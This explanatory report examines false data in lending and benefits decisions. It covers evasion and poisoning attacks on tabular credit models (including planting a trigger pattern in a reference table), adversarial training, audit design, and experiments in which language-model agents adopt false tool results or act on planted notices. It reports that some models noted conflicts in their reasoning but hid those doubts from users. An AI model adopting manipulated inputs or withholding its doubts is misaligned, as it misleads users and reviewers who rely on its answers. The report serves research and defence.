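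A model that is sensitive to noise is a problem even if nobody lies. If random shifts in the fields can change its answer, so can a mistyped figure or a slightly outdated balance, and an honest applicant could be denied a loan as a result.

It is unclear how far these results apply to lending. Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every field at once, whereas the loan applicant in the example changes only income. They also point out that some of the altered records might not correspond to any traffic that could exist. The budgets are at least in a relevant range. The standard deviation of annual income in a set of 396,030 Lending Club loans is about $61,600, so the example's lie of $4,140 a year is a change of 0.07 standard deviations.

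Nassiri and colleagues also poisoned the reference table, meaning they corrupted the examples that the model relies on. They added a distinctive pattern to 10 of the 2,000 past cases and labelled those cases harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious records with the same pattern as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% that way. Choosing which genuine cases went into the table, without altering them, had almost no effect. A lender that uses one of these models therefore needs to protect its file of past loans as well as check new applications.

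### How adversarial training works

The best-established defence against evasion is adversarial training, which teaches a model using attacked records. To apply it to a credit model, the developer takes a batch of past loans and attacks the current model to find the change to each record that misleads it most. Each record keeps its true outcome, so a loan that went bad still counts as bad even though the altered record looks better. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on these records. The developer repeats the process with new attacks, because the updated model will have different weaknesses. In symbols, the aim is:

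min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(h(x + δ), y) ]

θ is the set of weights of the model h, y is the true outcome, and L measures the error. The inner part finds the most damaging change that the rules and budget allow, and the outer part finds the weights that minimize that damage.

The table gives the percentage of bad Lending Club loans that each model caught, with and without a defence. The first five rows come from the benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, and the last two from Djilani and colleagues, who applied the same idea to the reference table instead of the weights.

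| Model | No defence, unaltered records | No defence, after CAA | Defended, unaltered records | Defended, after CAA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |

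The defence made TabTransformer and RLN far harder to fool, and both caught slightly more bad loans on unaltered records, but the defence barely helped VIME. STG, which had been the most robust network without a defence, lost most of its ability to detect bad loans. TabNet became impossible to fool only because it stopped flagging any bad loans, which makes it useless to a lender.

Retraining helped the foundation models much less. After Djilani and colleagues retrained TabPFNv2 this way, it caught only 12.0% of bad loans under attack. It caught 41.2% when they left the weights unchanged and replaced rows of the reference table with attacked versions that kept their true outcomes. When they used only the fast gradient method to prepare the table, it caught 14.7% under the full attack.

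The table leaves out the borrowers who repaid, and a model can catch more bad loans by flagging more people. Djilani and colleagues report other measures that help to rule this out for the foundation models. With the defence, TabPFNv2's overall accuracy on unaltered records fell from 68.1% to 67.5%, and the share of flagged loans that had gone bad fell from 33.9% to 33.4%. These drops are small, but about two-thirds of the borrowers the model flagged had repaid their loans, with or without the defence.

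### A test on peer-to-peer lending

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested how well a defence against one attack works against others. They used the 396,030 Lending Club loans and let the attacker change only six fields: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of the credit limit in use, postcode and loan purpose. They trained each defended model on 80% ordinary records and 20% attacked ones.

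The gradient attacks could move each numeric field by up to a tenth of its range. One, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step, and another takes 40 smaller ones. The two had identical effects on logistic regression, a weighted sum like the one described earlier, as expected when the best direction to move the fields is always the same. A third attack, DeepFool, searches for the nearest point at which the decision flips. The fourth, random corruption, pushes some fields to their extremes without using the model.

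The next table shows the percentage of bad loans that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, caught in each test.

| Training | Unaltered records | FGSM | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 |
| Against FGSM only | 68.4 | 94.4 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| Against a mixture of attacks | 75.0 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 |

Training against FGSM alone made the model worse at catching bad loans in unaltered records, but its overall accuracy on them rose from 82.4% to 84.6% because it flagged fewer people. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, this means missing roughly 900 more bad loans and wrongly flagging about 2,300 fewer borrowers who repaid. Lenders and borrowers might disagree about whether that is an improvement. Training against a mixture of attacks barely reduced performance on unaltered records and is the better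 choice here.

Oddly, the defended models caught about 95% of bad loans under attack but only 68% to 75% when the records were honest. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts fields by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. The gradient attacks also seem to have altered only the bad loans, because the share of good loans that the model passed didn't change. Any sign of tampering therefore meant that the loan was bad. In practice, applicants who lie exaggerate by different amounts, and some of them repay, so a lender shouldn't expect a rate near 95%.

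The data may also make the undefended models look better than they are. A common measure of a credit model is the probability that it ranks a random good loan above a random bad one, where guessing gives 0.5. The models in this study scored about 0.90 on unaltered Lending Club records, but the models Djilani and colleagues tested on their version of the data scored about 0.71. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data contain information that reveals the outcome. If this version does, and the attacks did not change that information, the attacks would have done less damage here than to a real lender's model.

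Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from another platform, Prosper, where the models scored about 0.70 on unaltered records. DeepFool reduced the neural network's score from 0.698 to 0.545, barely better than guessing. Training against a mixture of attacks raised the score under DeepFool to 0.759, again higher than on unaltered records.

### What a real applicant could do

Some of these attacks change fields that applicants don't control. Niewzwaag and colleagues treat card balances as self-reported, but a lender can usually get them from a credit report. They also describe no rule linking income to the debt-to-income ratio, so an attack could improve the ratio by more than the false income would justify. They acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and leave out lenders' checks.

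The budgets can also allow larger changes than they seem to. The size of a tenth of the annual income range depends on the highest income left after the researchers removed outliers. If that was $250,000, for example, the attack could add $25,000 a year, six times as much as the loan applicant needs to add. None of these studies gives the smallest successful lie in dollars, so it's unclear whether 11% is typical.

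Researchers who set a budget also assume that a larger lie is harder to tell. That makes sense for an image, where a large change is easy to see, but forging a payslip for $6,000 a month takes no more work than forging one for $3,445. Simonetto and colleagues note that nobody has tested the usual distance measures for tables against human judgement. A forger who invents a whole job changes the employer, job title, length of service and income together. This is a large change by any of these measures, but it may look more believable than a slightly altered income with no employer behind it. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed job title and length of employment from their data, so an invented job could affect their models' output only through the stated income.

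Few applicants could use a model's gradient to coordinate small changes across many fields, as in the experiments, but any applicant can claim a much higher income than the experiments' limit on changes would allow. The results are therefore most useful for comparing models and finding those that react to trivial changes, and less useful for estimating losses from fraud.

Adversarial training has a more basic limit with income, because some applicants really do earn the higher figure. To stop people who earn less than $3,445 from passing by adding up to $345, the lender in the example would have to require a reported income of $3,790. Honest applicants who earn between $3,445 and $3,789 would then lose loans they qualify for, and applicants who learned about the margin could overstate their income by more.

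## Can a decision rule remove the reason to lie?

A lender that raises its income requirement to allow for lying gives applicants a reason to lie by more. Strategic classification, a field that draws on computer science and economics, studies this problem. A decision maker commits to a rule, people learn or guess how it works, and each of them changes their features if they would gain more than they lose by doing so. The decision maker's aim is to find the rule that will work best once people have responded to it. Applicants need only a rough idea of what the rule rewards, whereas the evasion attacks on scoring models require someone to search for a model's weak points.

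### The applicant's calculation

The model in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, separates real improvement from faking. An applicant has true features x, such as income and debt. The rule multiplies each feature by a weight, w, and approves the applicant if the total reaches a threshold, θ. A rejected applicant can make a real change, δ, or a fake one, γ, which alters only what the lender sees. The applicant is approved if:

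w · (x + δ + γ) ≥ θ

Approval is worth V to the applicant, real improvement costs C(δ) and faking costs K(γ). If nobody checks, the applicant's net gain is V − C(δ) − K(γ). The applicant chooses the lowest-cost mix of improvement and faking that passes the threshold, or gives up if every such mix costs more than V.

The 36% limit in the loan example is a rule of this kind, because it amounts to 0.36 × income − debt payments ≥ 0. With a true income of $3,100 and debt payments of $1,240, the applicant falls short by $124. Paying off a debt with payments of $124 a month would close the gap and make the loan safer. Claiming another $345 of income would also close the gap, but without making the loan safer.

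Suppose approval is worth $500 to the applicant, and faking costs $20 in money and trouble for each $100 added to monthly income. The lie then costs $69 and leaves a gain of $431. An honest applicant would pay off the debt, but one who cares only about cost will lie unless paying it off costs less than $69.

At these prices an applicant can afford to add up to $2,500 a month, so a margin of $345 is too small. To keep out everyone who earns less than $3,444, the lender would have to require a reported income of about $5,944. The rule would then sort applicants correctly only if qualified applicants who earn less than that also lied. Someone who really earns $3,500, for example, would have to invent another $2,444, at a cost of $489, to get a loan they qualify for.

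Even that option is unavailable when a field has a maximum. An employer cannot ask for more than a degree, so if applicants can easily fake one, it must either accept everyone who claims a degree or ignore the field.

### Measuring the cost of manipulation in Kenya

Kenyan lenders use smartphone apps that judge borrowers partly by how they use their phones. Borrowers have learned to exploit these apps. In a case Bloomberg reported in 2015, a fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

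In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a rule designed to withstand this kind of behaviour. They built an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and 1,557 adults in Nairobi installed it. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income.

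The researchers first measured how people used their phones when they had nothing to gain from changing. In these control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data got the same payment. In other weeks, each person received an incentive for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The amounts were also random, and some were negative, so the researchers could estimate how much each behaviour changed for each cent of incentive.

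They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs ½ × c × d², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. Someone who earns β cents per unit will then change the behaviour by β/c units. The estimated c was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so paying one cent for each would lead to about 29 more texts but only two more calls. Calls received were harder to change than calls made, and average call length hardly changed. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

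### Discounting the fields that are cheap to change

The usual way to build such a rule is to fit weights to past data. The researchers used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. It assumes that people will keep behaving as they did when nobody was paying them. The new estimator instead chooses the constant α and the weights β that minimise the average of:

[y − α − β · (x + C⁻¹β)]²

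Here y is the payment the person ought to get, x is their natural behaviour, C contains the measured costs, and C⁻¹β is the change in behaviour that the weights will cause. A larger weight makes a field count for more but also gives people a stronger reason to change that field.

Manipulation would do no harm if everyone changed their data by the same amount, because a lender who knew that every applicant added exactly $345 could subtract it. But people differ, so a high figure may reflect either a high income or a talent for gaming. The estimator therefore shrinks the weights on fields that some people can change much more easily than others. LASSO deducted 0.40 cents from predicted income for each text sent, while the new rule deducted 0.11 cents. The weight on calls made, which are harder to change, fell only from 0.63 to 0.54 cents.

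In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. Some saw only the goal, while others saw the full formula and a calculator to work out their earnings. The table shows the typical error in payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

| What participants saw | Standard rule | Robust rule |
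|---|---:|---:|
| Only the goal | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The full formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference that chance would not easily explain. For income alone, the gap was 5% and could well have been chance. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, revealing it raised the error by 23%, while revealing the robust rule instead raised the error by 9.3%.

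These gains are useful but much smaller than the researchers' model had predicted. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule once people knew the formula, but participants did far less damage. The benefit may also be smaller for other predictions. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the researchers explain that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare, and that these may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Phone use was also a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining under 3% of the variation.

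A lender could instead retrain its model as applicants adapt. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. Each new model is trained as if applicants will keep behaving as they did in the latest data, but they adapt to the new model and it becomes out of date. A lender could also drop every field that is easy to change, but this would discard useful information.

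Experiments to measure how hard each behaviour is to change are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each one. The guesses correlated only loosely with the experimental measurements (0.30). In simulations, rules based on the guesses still predicted income substantially better than LASSO, but predicted intelligence no better. A lender could try something similar by asking its fraud investigators what a forged payslip costs.

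The comparison with payslips is limited, because the Kenyan participants really did send the extra texts. Their phone records were accurate but had become a worse guide to income. Forging a payslip probably takes the same work whether the lie is large or small. If so, giving income less weight prevents lying only when even the largest believable lie would gain the applicant too little to be worth the forgery. The lender would also be giving less weight to the incomes of honest applicants, which help a lot in predicting whether they can repay.

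### When a check makes lying unprofitable

If the lender verifies some incomes, it can go on giving income its full weight. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add two quantities to the model: p, the chance of catching a fake, and Δ, the difference between being approved and being caught. Faking stops paying when:

p × Δ ≥ D

D is what the applicant gains by faking instead of taking the best honest option. In the loan example, an applicant who cannot afford to improve gains $431. The chance of detection needed to cancel this out depends on what a caught applicant loses:

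| Consequence of being caught | Total loss (Δ) | Detection needed (p) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loses the loan | $500 | 86% |
| Pays $2,000 but keeps the loan | $2,000 | 22% |
| Loses the loan and pays $2,000 | $2,500 | 17% |
| Loses the loan and pays $20,000 | $20,500 | 2.1% |

To remove the reason to lie, a lender that can only refuse the loan would have to check nearly everyone. With a $2,000 penalty, it would need to check only about 22% of applicants. These figures assume that a check always exposes a lie. If checks expose only 80% of lies, the 22% rises to 27%.

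Honest alternatives also reduce the checking needed. If the applicant could clear the debt for a total of $300, faking would save only $231, and a 12% chance of paying $2,000 would deter it. The applicant would then clear the debt instead of giving up on the loan.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give an example in which an applicant can fake income, fake savings or earn a real credential. Faking savings is the applicant's best option when the chance of detection is 5%, but earning the credential is best when it is 40% and the costs and penalties are the same. So whether a field encourages cheating or effort depends on the checks as well as the decision rule.

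### Whom to check

Checking people at random is close to the best policy for a loan or benefit that goes to everyone who passes a threshold. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an agency that gets some facts from official records and others from the applicant. The agency can check only a limited number of people, and anyone it catches lying loses the benefit and pays a fine.

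They proved that the agency should give everyone who passed, and might have lied to do so, an equal chance of being checked, because liars would switch to any claims it checked less often. It should not check people who would have passed whatever the truth about their self-reported facts, and it should always check a report that cannot be true.

In this model faking a record costs nothing, so the chance of a check has to be at least 1/(1 + c), where c is the fine divided by the value of the benefit. With a $2,000 fine and a loan worth $500, that is 20%. The table gives a slightly lower figure, 17%, because it counts the cost of faking. If 1,000 approved applicants could have lied, the lender needs about 200 checks.

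Working out who could have lied is easy for a simple rule like the 36% limit, but it can be hard if the score depends on complicated combinations of facts. Estornell and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Calculating how much incentive to lie remains under the best policy is harder still, but an agency can estimate that incentive by simulation if it can identify each applicant's lowest possible score.

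Hiring is more difficult because places are limited, so an applicant's chance of success depends on what everyone else claims. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard even with four applicants. A simple alternative is to give everyone selected the same chance of being checked, which removes the incentive to lie if that chance is at least 1/(1 + c), where c is the fine for lying. An employer usually can't impose a fine, so c is zero and it must check everyone it selects. That is practical for ten interviewees but not for thousands of applicants, so the employer has to check applicants after shortlisting them and replace anyone who fails.

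### Which fields to check, and how hard to punish

A lender also has to divide its checks among fields. An applicant who could fake either income or savings will stop only when both are risky to fake, so checking only one may move the lying to the other. Other applicants might be able to fake savings or job history.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that finding the best allocation of checks is NP-hard when there are many such overlapping options and the number of checks is capped. The problem is manageable if the lender has only a few fields to verify. It is also manageable with many fields if the lender can buy unlimited checks at a set price and values deterring lies but not catching the people who still lie.

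More checking is not always better, because it also leads to more false accusations. Suppose 5% of checks on honest applicants end in a false accusation. Checking 22% of applicants would then mean wrongly accusing about 11 in every 1,000 honest applicants. Checking 50% would raise that number to 25 without deterring any more applicants like the one in the example.

Real applicants differ in how much they fear being caught, so extra checks would deter a few more of them, at a rising cost. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that some applicants usually still lie under the best policy.

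The size of the penalty matters too. A 17% chance of losing $2,500 and a 2.1% chance of losing $20,500 deter the same lie, and a lender that pays for its own checks will prefer the second. Wrongly accused applicants lose about $21,500 in total for every 1,000 honest applicants under either policy. But under the harsher one, a single person bears nearly all of that loss, and losing $20,500 can ruin a household that might recover from losing $2,500.

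For this reason, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a planner who cares about the falsely accused would choose lower penalties and more checks. If the reward for lying rose, the planner would add checks and leave the penalty unchanged. Their results come from theory and simulations. Unlike the Kenyan researchers, they did not test their rules on people.

### What if people do not know the rule?

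People can respond precisely to a rule only if they know it, and many applicants don't. When the Kenyan participants saw only the goal, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they saw the formula. Keeping the formula secret therefore protected the standard rule fairly well, at least over a few weeks and with small prizes.

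Secrecy would probably protect an income field much less than a count of texts sent. Few people can guess whether sending more texts makes them look rich, but everyone knows that lenders prefer higher incomes, and Fannie Mae publishes its limits. People also guess at the rules in benefits systems. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Secrecy also conflicts with the right to an explanation, since EU data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

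When a lender keeps its checking rate secret, applicants decide whether to lie based on the rate they imagine. If the lender checks 22% of applicants but they believe it checks 10%, lying still looks profitable. The lender does better to announce the rate and keep to it.

### Honest mistakes

A penalty cannot deter a mistake, because people don't know when they are making one. Estornell and colleagues treat any difference between the reported and true values as a lie, so their policy would fine someone who misread a form as heavily as a forger. In UK benefits, DWP's estimates imply that claimants' errors cost more than a quarter as much as fraud, so the policy would fine many honest people.

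The agency could penalise only people it can show meant to deceive, but that weakens the deterrent. If it can prove intent in half the cases where someone lied, it has to check 43% of applicants instead of 22% to make the example's lie unprofitable. The extra checking still seems better than fining people for mistakes, especially in benefits, where a claimant may have no savings to pay with. How an agency should treat someone while it is still unsure is a separate question.

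### Lies by someone other than the applicant

All these calculations assume that the person who lies is the one who gains from the decision and pays the penalty. A clerk who overstates an applicant's income for a bribe weighs the bribe against the risk of losing their job and ignores any fine on the applicant. The same inequality can still hold for the clerk if somebody outside the clerk's office checks the entries and the clerk has enough to lose.

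Officials can also exploit the rule itself. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility and manipulation then came to the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also cite a finding that when the people running a programme are corrupt, adding more indicators of poverty can make benefits less accurately targeted, because outsiders find it harder to verify who qualifies.

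Audits can punish honest applicants if the records used for checking are false. Estornell and colleagues assume that official records are accurate and that only applicants' own statements might be lies. If an employer tells the payroll feed that a worker earns $3,100 a month when the true wage is $4,200, a worker who truthfully claims $4,200 on a loan application will fail an audit, lose the loan and pay the fine. More frequent audits would punish more such people, and the employer would lose nothing.

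Incentives to be honest are weakest when the record holder falsifies the records. The acting head of the Social Security Administration ordered the false death dates of April 2025, which harmed the immigrants on the list. Checking applicants, however often, would not have changed his incentives. A penalty for him would have had to come from outside the agency, such as from a court or Congress.

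## Do language models notice that the data they are given is false?

Some false records will reach the model despite penalties and audits. A scoring model can only calculate with the numbers it is given. A language model has learned about wages, employers and qualifications from its training text, so it might flag a value that looks wrong, but in experiments it seldom does. Language models often repeat plausible false data even when they can answer correctly without it, and their answers rarely mention the doubts that appear in their reasoning.

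Most of these experiments test agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as a search engine or a database, and read the results. The false data doesn't tell the model what to do. Text that an attacker writes to persuade or instruct a model is a separate problem.

### Fourteen models and three unreliable tools

Yang and colleagues found that 14 models passed on false search results 68.0% of the time. They also tested two other tools. The models summarised documents using reports from a second language model, and did arithmetic using a program that ran their code. In each case the researchers took the tool's result and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

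Each of the 418 search questions had three false answers, chosen in advance. For the question of who the German chancellor is, these might be Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; "11", the answer to a different question; and "Teslan Fengrave", who does not exist. Another language model rewrote the search results so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. In the arithmetic task, the software multiplied or divided every number the program printed by a factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. In the summaries, a false claim replaced one of the main claims.

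The adoption rate is how often the model's final answer uses the false content when that content reaches the model. The override rate is the adoption rate for only the questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the averages for the plausible kind of false data.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
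|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model's summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better sign of a problem, because relying on search is reasonable when a model can't answer on its own. Overriding is usually reasonable too when the answer may have changed, such as who holds an office, but the override rate for search stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after being given false search results.

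Models adopted implausible answers less often than plausible ones. They still adopted made-up names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time, and unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor, 12.6% of the time. An invented employer on a loan application is more like the made-up name Teslan Fengrave than like "11", because it is the right kind of answer and only a search for the company would show that it doesn't exist.

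Larger models generally resisted false answers better, but not with every tool. The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. They adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%. Each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without, so the override rates are rough estimates. Claude Sonnet 5's could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%. Companies have released stronger models since.

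### Doubts that stay out of the answer

Models often called a tool more times when its results were false, especially when running code, which suggests that they had detected a problem. The reasoning that some models write before answering gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues examined 173 arithmetic problems on which a reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Think, gave the false result. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of them and contained the correct number in 64.2%, but only 12 of the final answers warned the user. A smaller version, Qwen3-30B-Think, wrote the correct number in its reasoning in 73.0% of such cases and never warned the user.

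The 96.0% figure probably overstates how often the model suspected the data, because it also counts remarks about rounding and formatting. It is harder to explain away cases where the correct number appears in the reasoning and a different one in the answer. The prompt had told the models to use the code tool, so they may have treated its output as what the user wanted. That would justify reporting the tool's number, but the models should still have mentioned their doubt.

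Of the search and arithmetic answers that repeated false content, 4.2% contained a warning. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, accounted for most of these warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%. Muse warned the user in 53.3% of the searches in which it adopted a false answer, so the other models' failure to warn doesn't seem inevitable.

In a loan case, a reviewer might read that the applicant's debt ratio is 29.5% and never learn that the model's reasoning included doubts about the income. A lender could search the reasoning for such doubts, but GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of the arithmetic cases. The model may have detected fewer conflicts, or the summaries may have left them out.

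For arithmetic, the source of the false numbers also matters. Averaged over six models, adoption fell from 40.2% when the tool supplied them to 1.8% when the user did, presumably because the models did the sums themselves. For search, adoption was about the same whether the false information came from the user (77.4%) or the tool (75.4%).

### Telling the model to check

Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on the same six models: to check tool results against the model's own knowledge ("compare"), to investigate conflicts with further tool calls ("verify"), and to report conflicts to the user ("disclose"). The table shows the models' accuracy when the tool returned correct results and how often they adopted false ones.

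| Instruction | Search: accuracy with honest data | Search: adoption of false data | Code: accuracy with honest data | Code: adoption of false data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 99.9% | 38.6% |

The "compare" instruction reduced adoption of false results the most in search, but it also made the models doubt honest results. It would do much more harm than good where most records are true. If 20 in every 1,000 records were false and the search figures applied, the instruction would stop the model from adopting one or two false records and cause about 32 new errors on honest ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, roughly 30% of records would have to be false before it was worth using. "Verify" did not make the models doubt honest results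 in these tests and is the better default, although models told to verify still adopted 70.0% of the false search answers.

Labeling the search results also did little to stop models from adopting false answers. Marking results as unreliable cut adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, and marking them as highly reliable left it at 74.9%. Naming a source made even less difference. Models adopted false answers 72.2% of the time when the label was Reuters, a news agency, and 72.0% when it was Reddit, a discussion site. Telling a model where a record came from therefore doesn't ensure that the model will give it the right weight.

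Retraining the models didn't solve the problem either. The most successful method trained them on pairs of responses to the same false data, with the response that resisted the data marked as preferred. At best, it reduced adoption of the false data by 4.7 percentage points, and it lowered accuracy on honest data by 1.7 points.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of three models as they read the code tool's output. A simple classifier could tell from this activity, almost without error, whether the output was false. When the researchers pushed the activity in the "false" direction, the models adopted the output less often, but only one clearly became more accurate. A strong push made all three worse at using honest data.

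### False data in financial advice

Of these experiments, the one closest to lending concerns advice about shares. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed 23-turn conversations with ten investors, with seven models as the adviser. At each turn the adviser looked up market data on ten companies and recommended a few of them. The researchers ran every conversation once with honest data and once with false data.

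The false data reversed each share's risk score on a 1-to-5 scale, so Tesla went from the riskiest rating to the safest. Other figures and news headlines supported the reversal. A recommendation counted as unsuitable if, by the true scores, any share in it was too risky for the investor's stated tolerance.

The models gave unsuitable advice in 65% to 93% of turns with false data, compared with 46% to 78% with honest data. The rate was high even with honest data partly because there were only ten shares to choose from. False data also made the unsuitable advice more serious. The usual measure of quality, which compares recommendations with an expert ranking that is the same for every investor, barely changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell only from 0.744 to 0.723. A lender that tracks only its model's average performance could miss harm to particular applicants in the same way.

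In 1,563 turns with false data, no model questioned whether the data was reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the reversal in about five of its 230 turns but accepted the figures.

Wu and colleagues also tried subtler changes on Claude. Moving risk scores by at most one point produced unsuitable advice in 93.9% of turns, about as often as the full reversal did. The evidence that false headlines alone work as an attack is weaker. They changed Claude's rankings by 0.176 on a scale where 0 means identical lists, but repeating a conversation with honest data changed the commercial models' rankings by 0.174 to 0.230.

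Wu and colleagues tested whether a model registers false data internally by recording the activity of Gemma 3 12B when it was given honest, reversed and randomly shuffled scores. If the model had reacted only to the text being different, reversing and shuffling would have shifted its activity in the same direction, with a similarity close to 1. The average similarity was 0.515. They conclude that the model distinguishes the manipulation internally but doesn't use that information in its advice.

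This is weak evidence that the model "knows" the data is false. Reversed and shuffled scores are different data, so the model would probably process them somewhat differently even if it recognised neither as untrue. The researchers also examined only one fairly small model. Yang and colleagues' classifier has a similar weakness, since it might have detected some other difference in the altered numbers, such as an unexpected sign.

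A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, has better evidence that noticing false data is not enough. In one test, a leading model compared the market data with what it had learned in training. It flagged the false data in 99% to 100% of turns, but its recommendations were no more suitable overall. Asking a model to check its own work also failed, because the check used the same false data. The researchers conclude that safe use probably requires a suitability check against a source the agent cannot influence. In lending, a model's warning would likewise have to trigger something outside the model, such as a program that holds back the recommendation.

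### False search results and false notices

Yang and colleagues rewrote every search result that bore on the answer, but a single false passage can be enough to mislead a model. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Potemkin, software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. Five models judged whether claims were true after reading ten passages. With no false passages, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. This rose to 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. These figures exclude cases in which the model declined to give a verdict.

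The style of the false passages also mattered. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the models in 54.8% of verdicts, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for vague rumours. Payroll database entries are also very neutral in tone.

Zhan and colleagues also found that models rejected true claims roughly twice as often when the wording was cautious, such as "results suggest". If that applies to wage reports, a model might doubt an honest employer who marks a figure as provisional. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

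Agents can also fail to check a claim when a check is available. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, created 55 office and software tasks, each with a misleading claim and a way to find out the truth. In one task, the user asks the agent to upload a payment report to a particular address, and the agent then finds a false notice that the address is out of date and it should use another. The agents acted on the false claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%).

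That figure doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The researchers used the results of each round of tasks to guide how they wrote the next, and they describe the benchmark, EnvTrustBench, as a stress test. Some of the false claims, such as the notice about the address, are also close to being instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the Claude Code software, acted on the false claim in 55.3% of runs, compared with 96.4% for the worst combination of model and software. Claude was never misled in one task about whether to change a database. In the run that Sheng and colleagues examined, it read a downloaded script, recognised that running it would overwrite the decision it had to make, and checked the current official records first.

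### Why some agents recover

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, seems to contradict these results. It describes 3,175 runs in which the researchers took an agent that had answered a question correctly, falsified one important tool result, and let the agent continue from there. In 87.5% of the runs they judged, the agent still reached the correct answer. Recovery rates ranged from 71–78% for Llama-3.3-70B to 94–98% for GPT-4.1, an older model.

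The main reason for the difference is probably that every later tool call in the ICML runs returned unaltered results, so an agent that searched again could find the truth. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a second search gave the same false answer, and running the code again changed the numbers by the same factor. The ICML runs also used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly with its tools, which removed the hardest ones.

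Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this explanation more directly. They gave agents small tables of business data and questions such as which shop had the highest revenue. The tables were correct, but the tool that read them returned a false result, such as the right amount with the wrong shop's name. One such error per task cut the success rate of GPT-based agents by 26 to 39 percentage points.

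In a further experiment, the researchers controlled the data that agents received when they checked a second time. When the second check returned correct data, agents that started over were right in 48 of 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48. Each group was wrong in all 48 of its runs when the check returned the same false data. This is strong evidence that recovery depends on what the check returns. However, the experiment covered only 24 tasks, run twice each, on three public tables, and the researchers fixed the first tool call.

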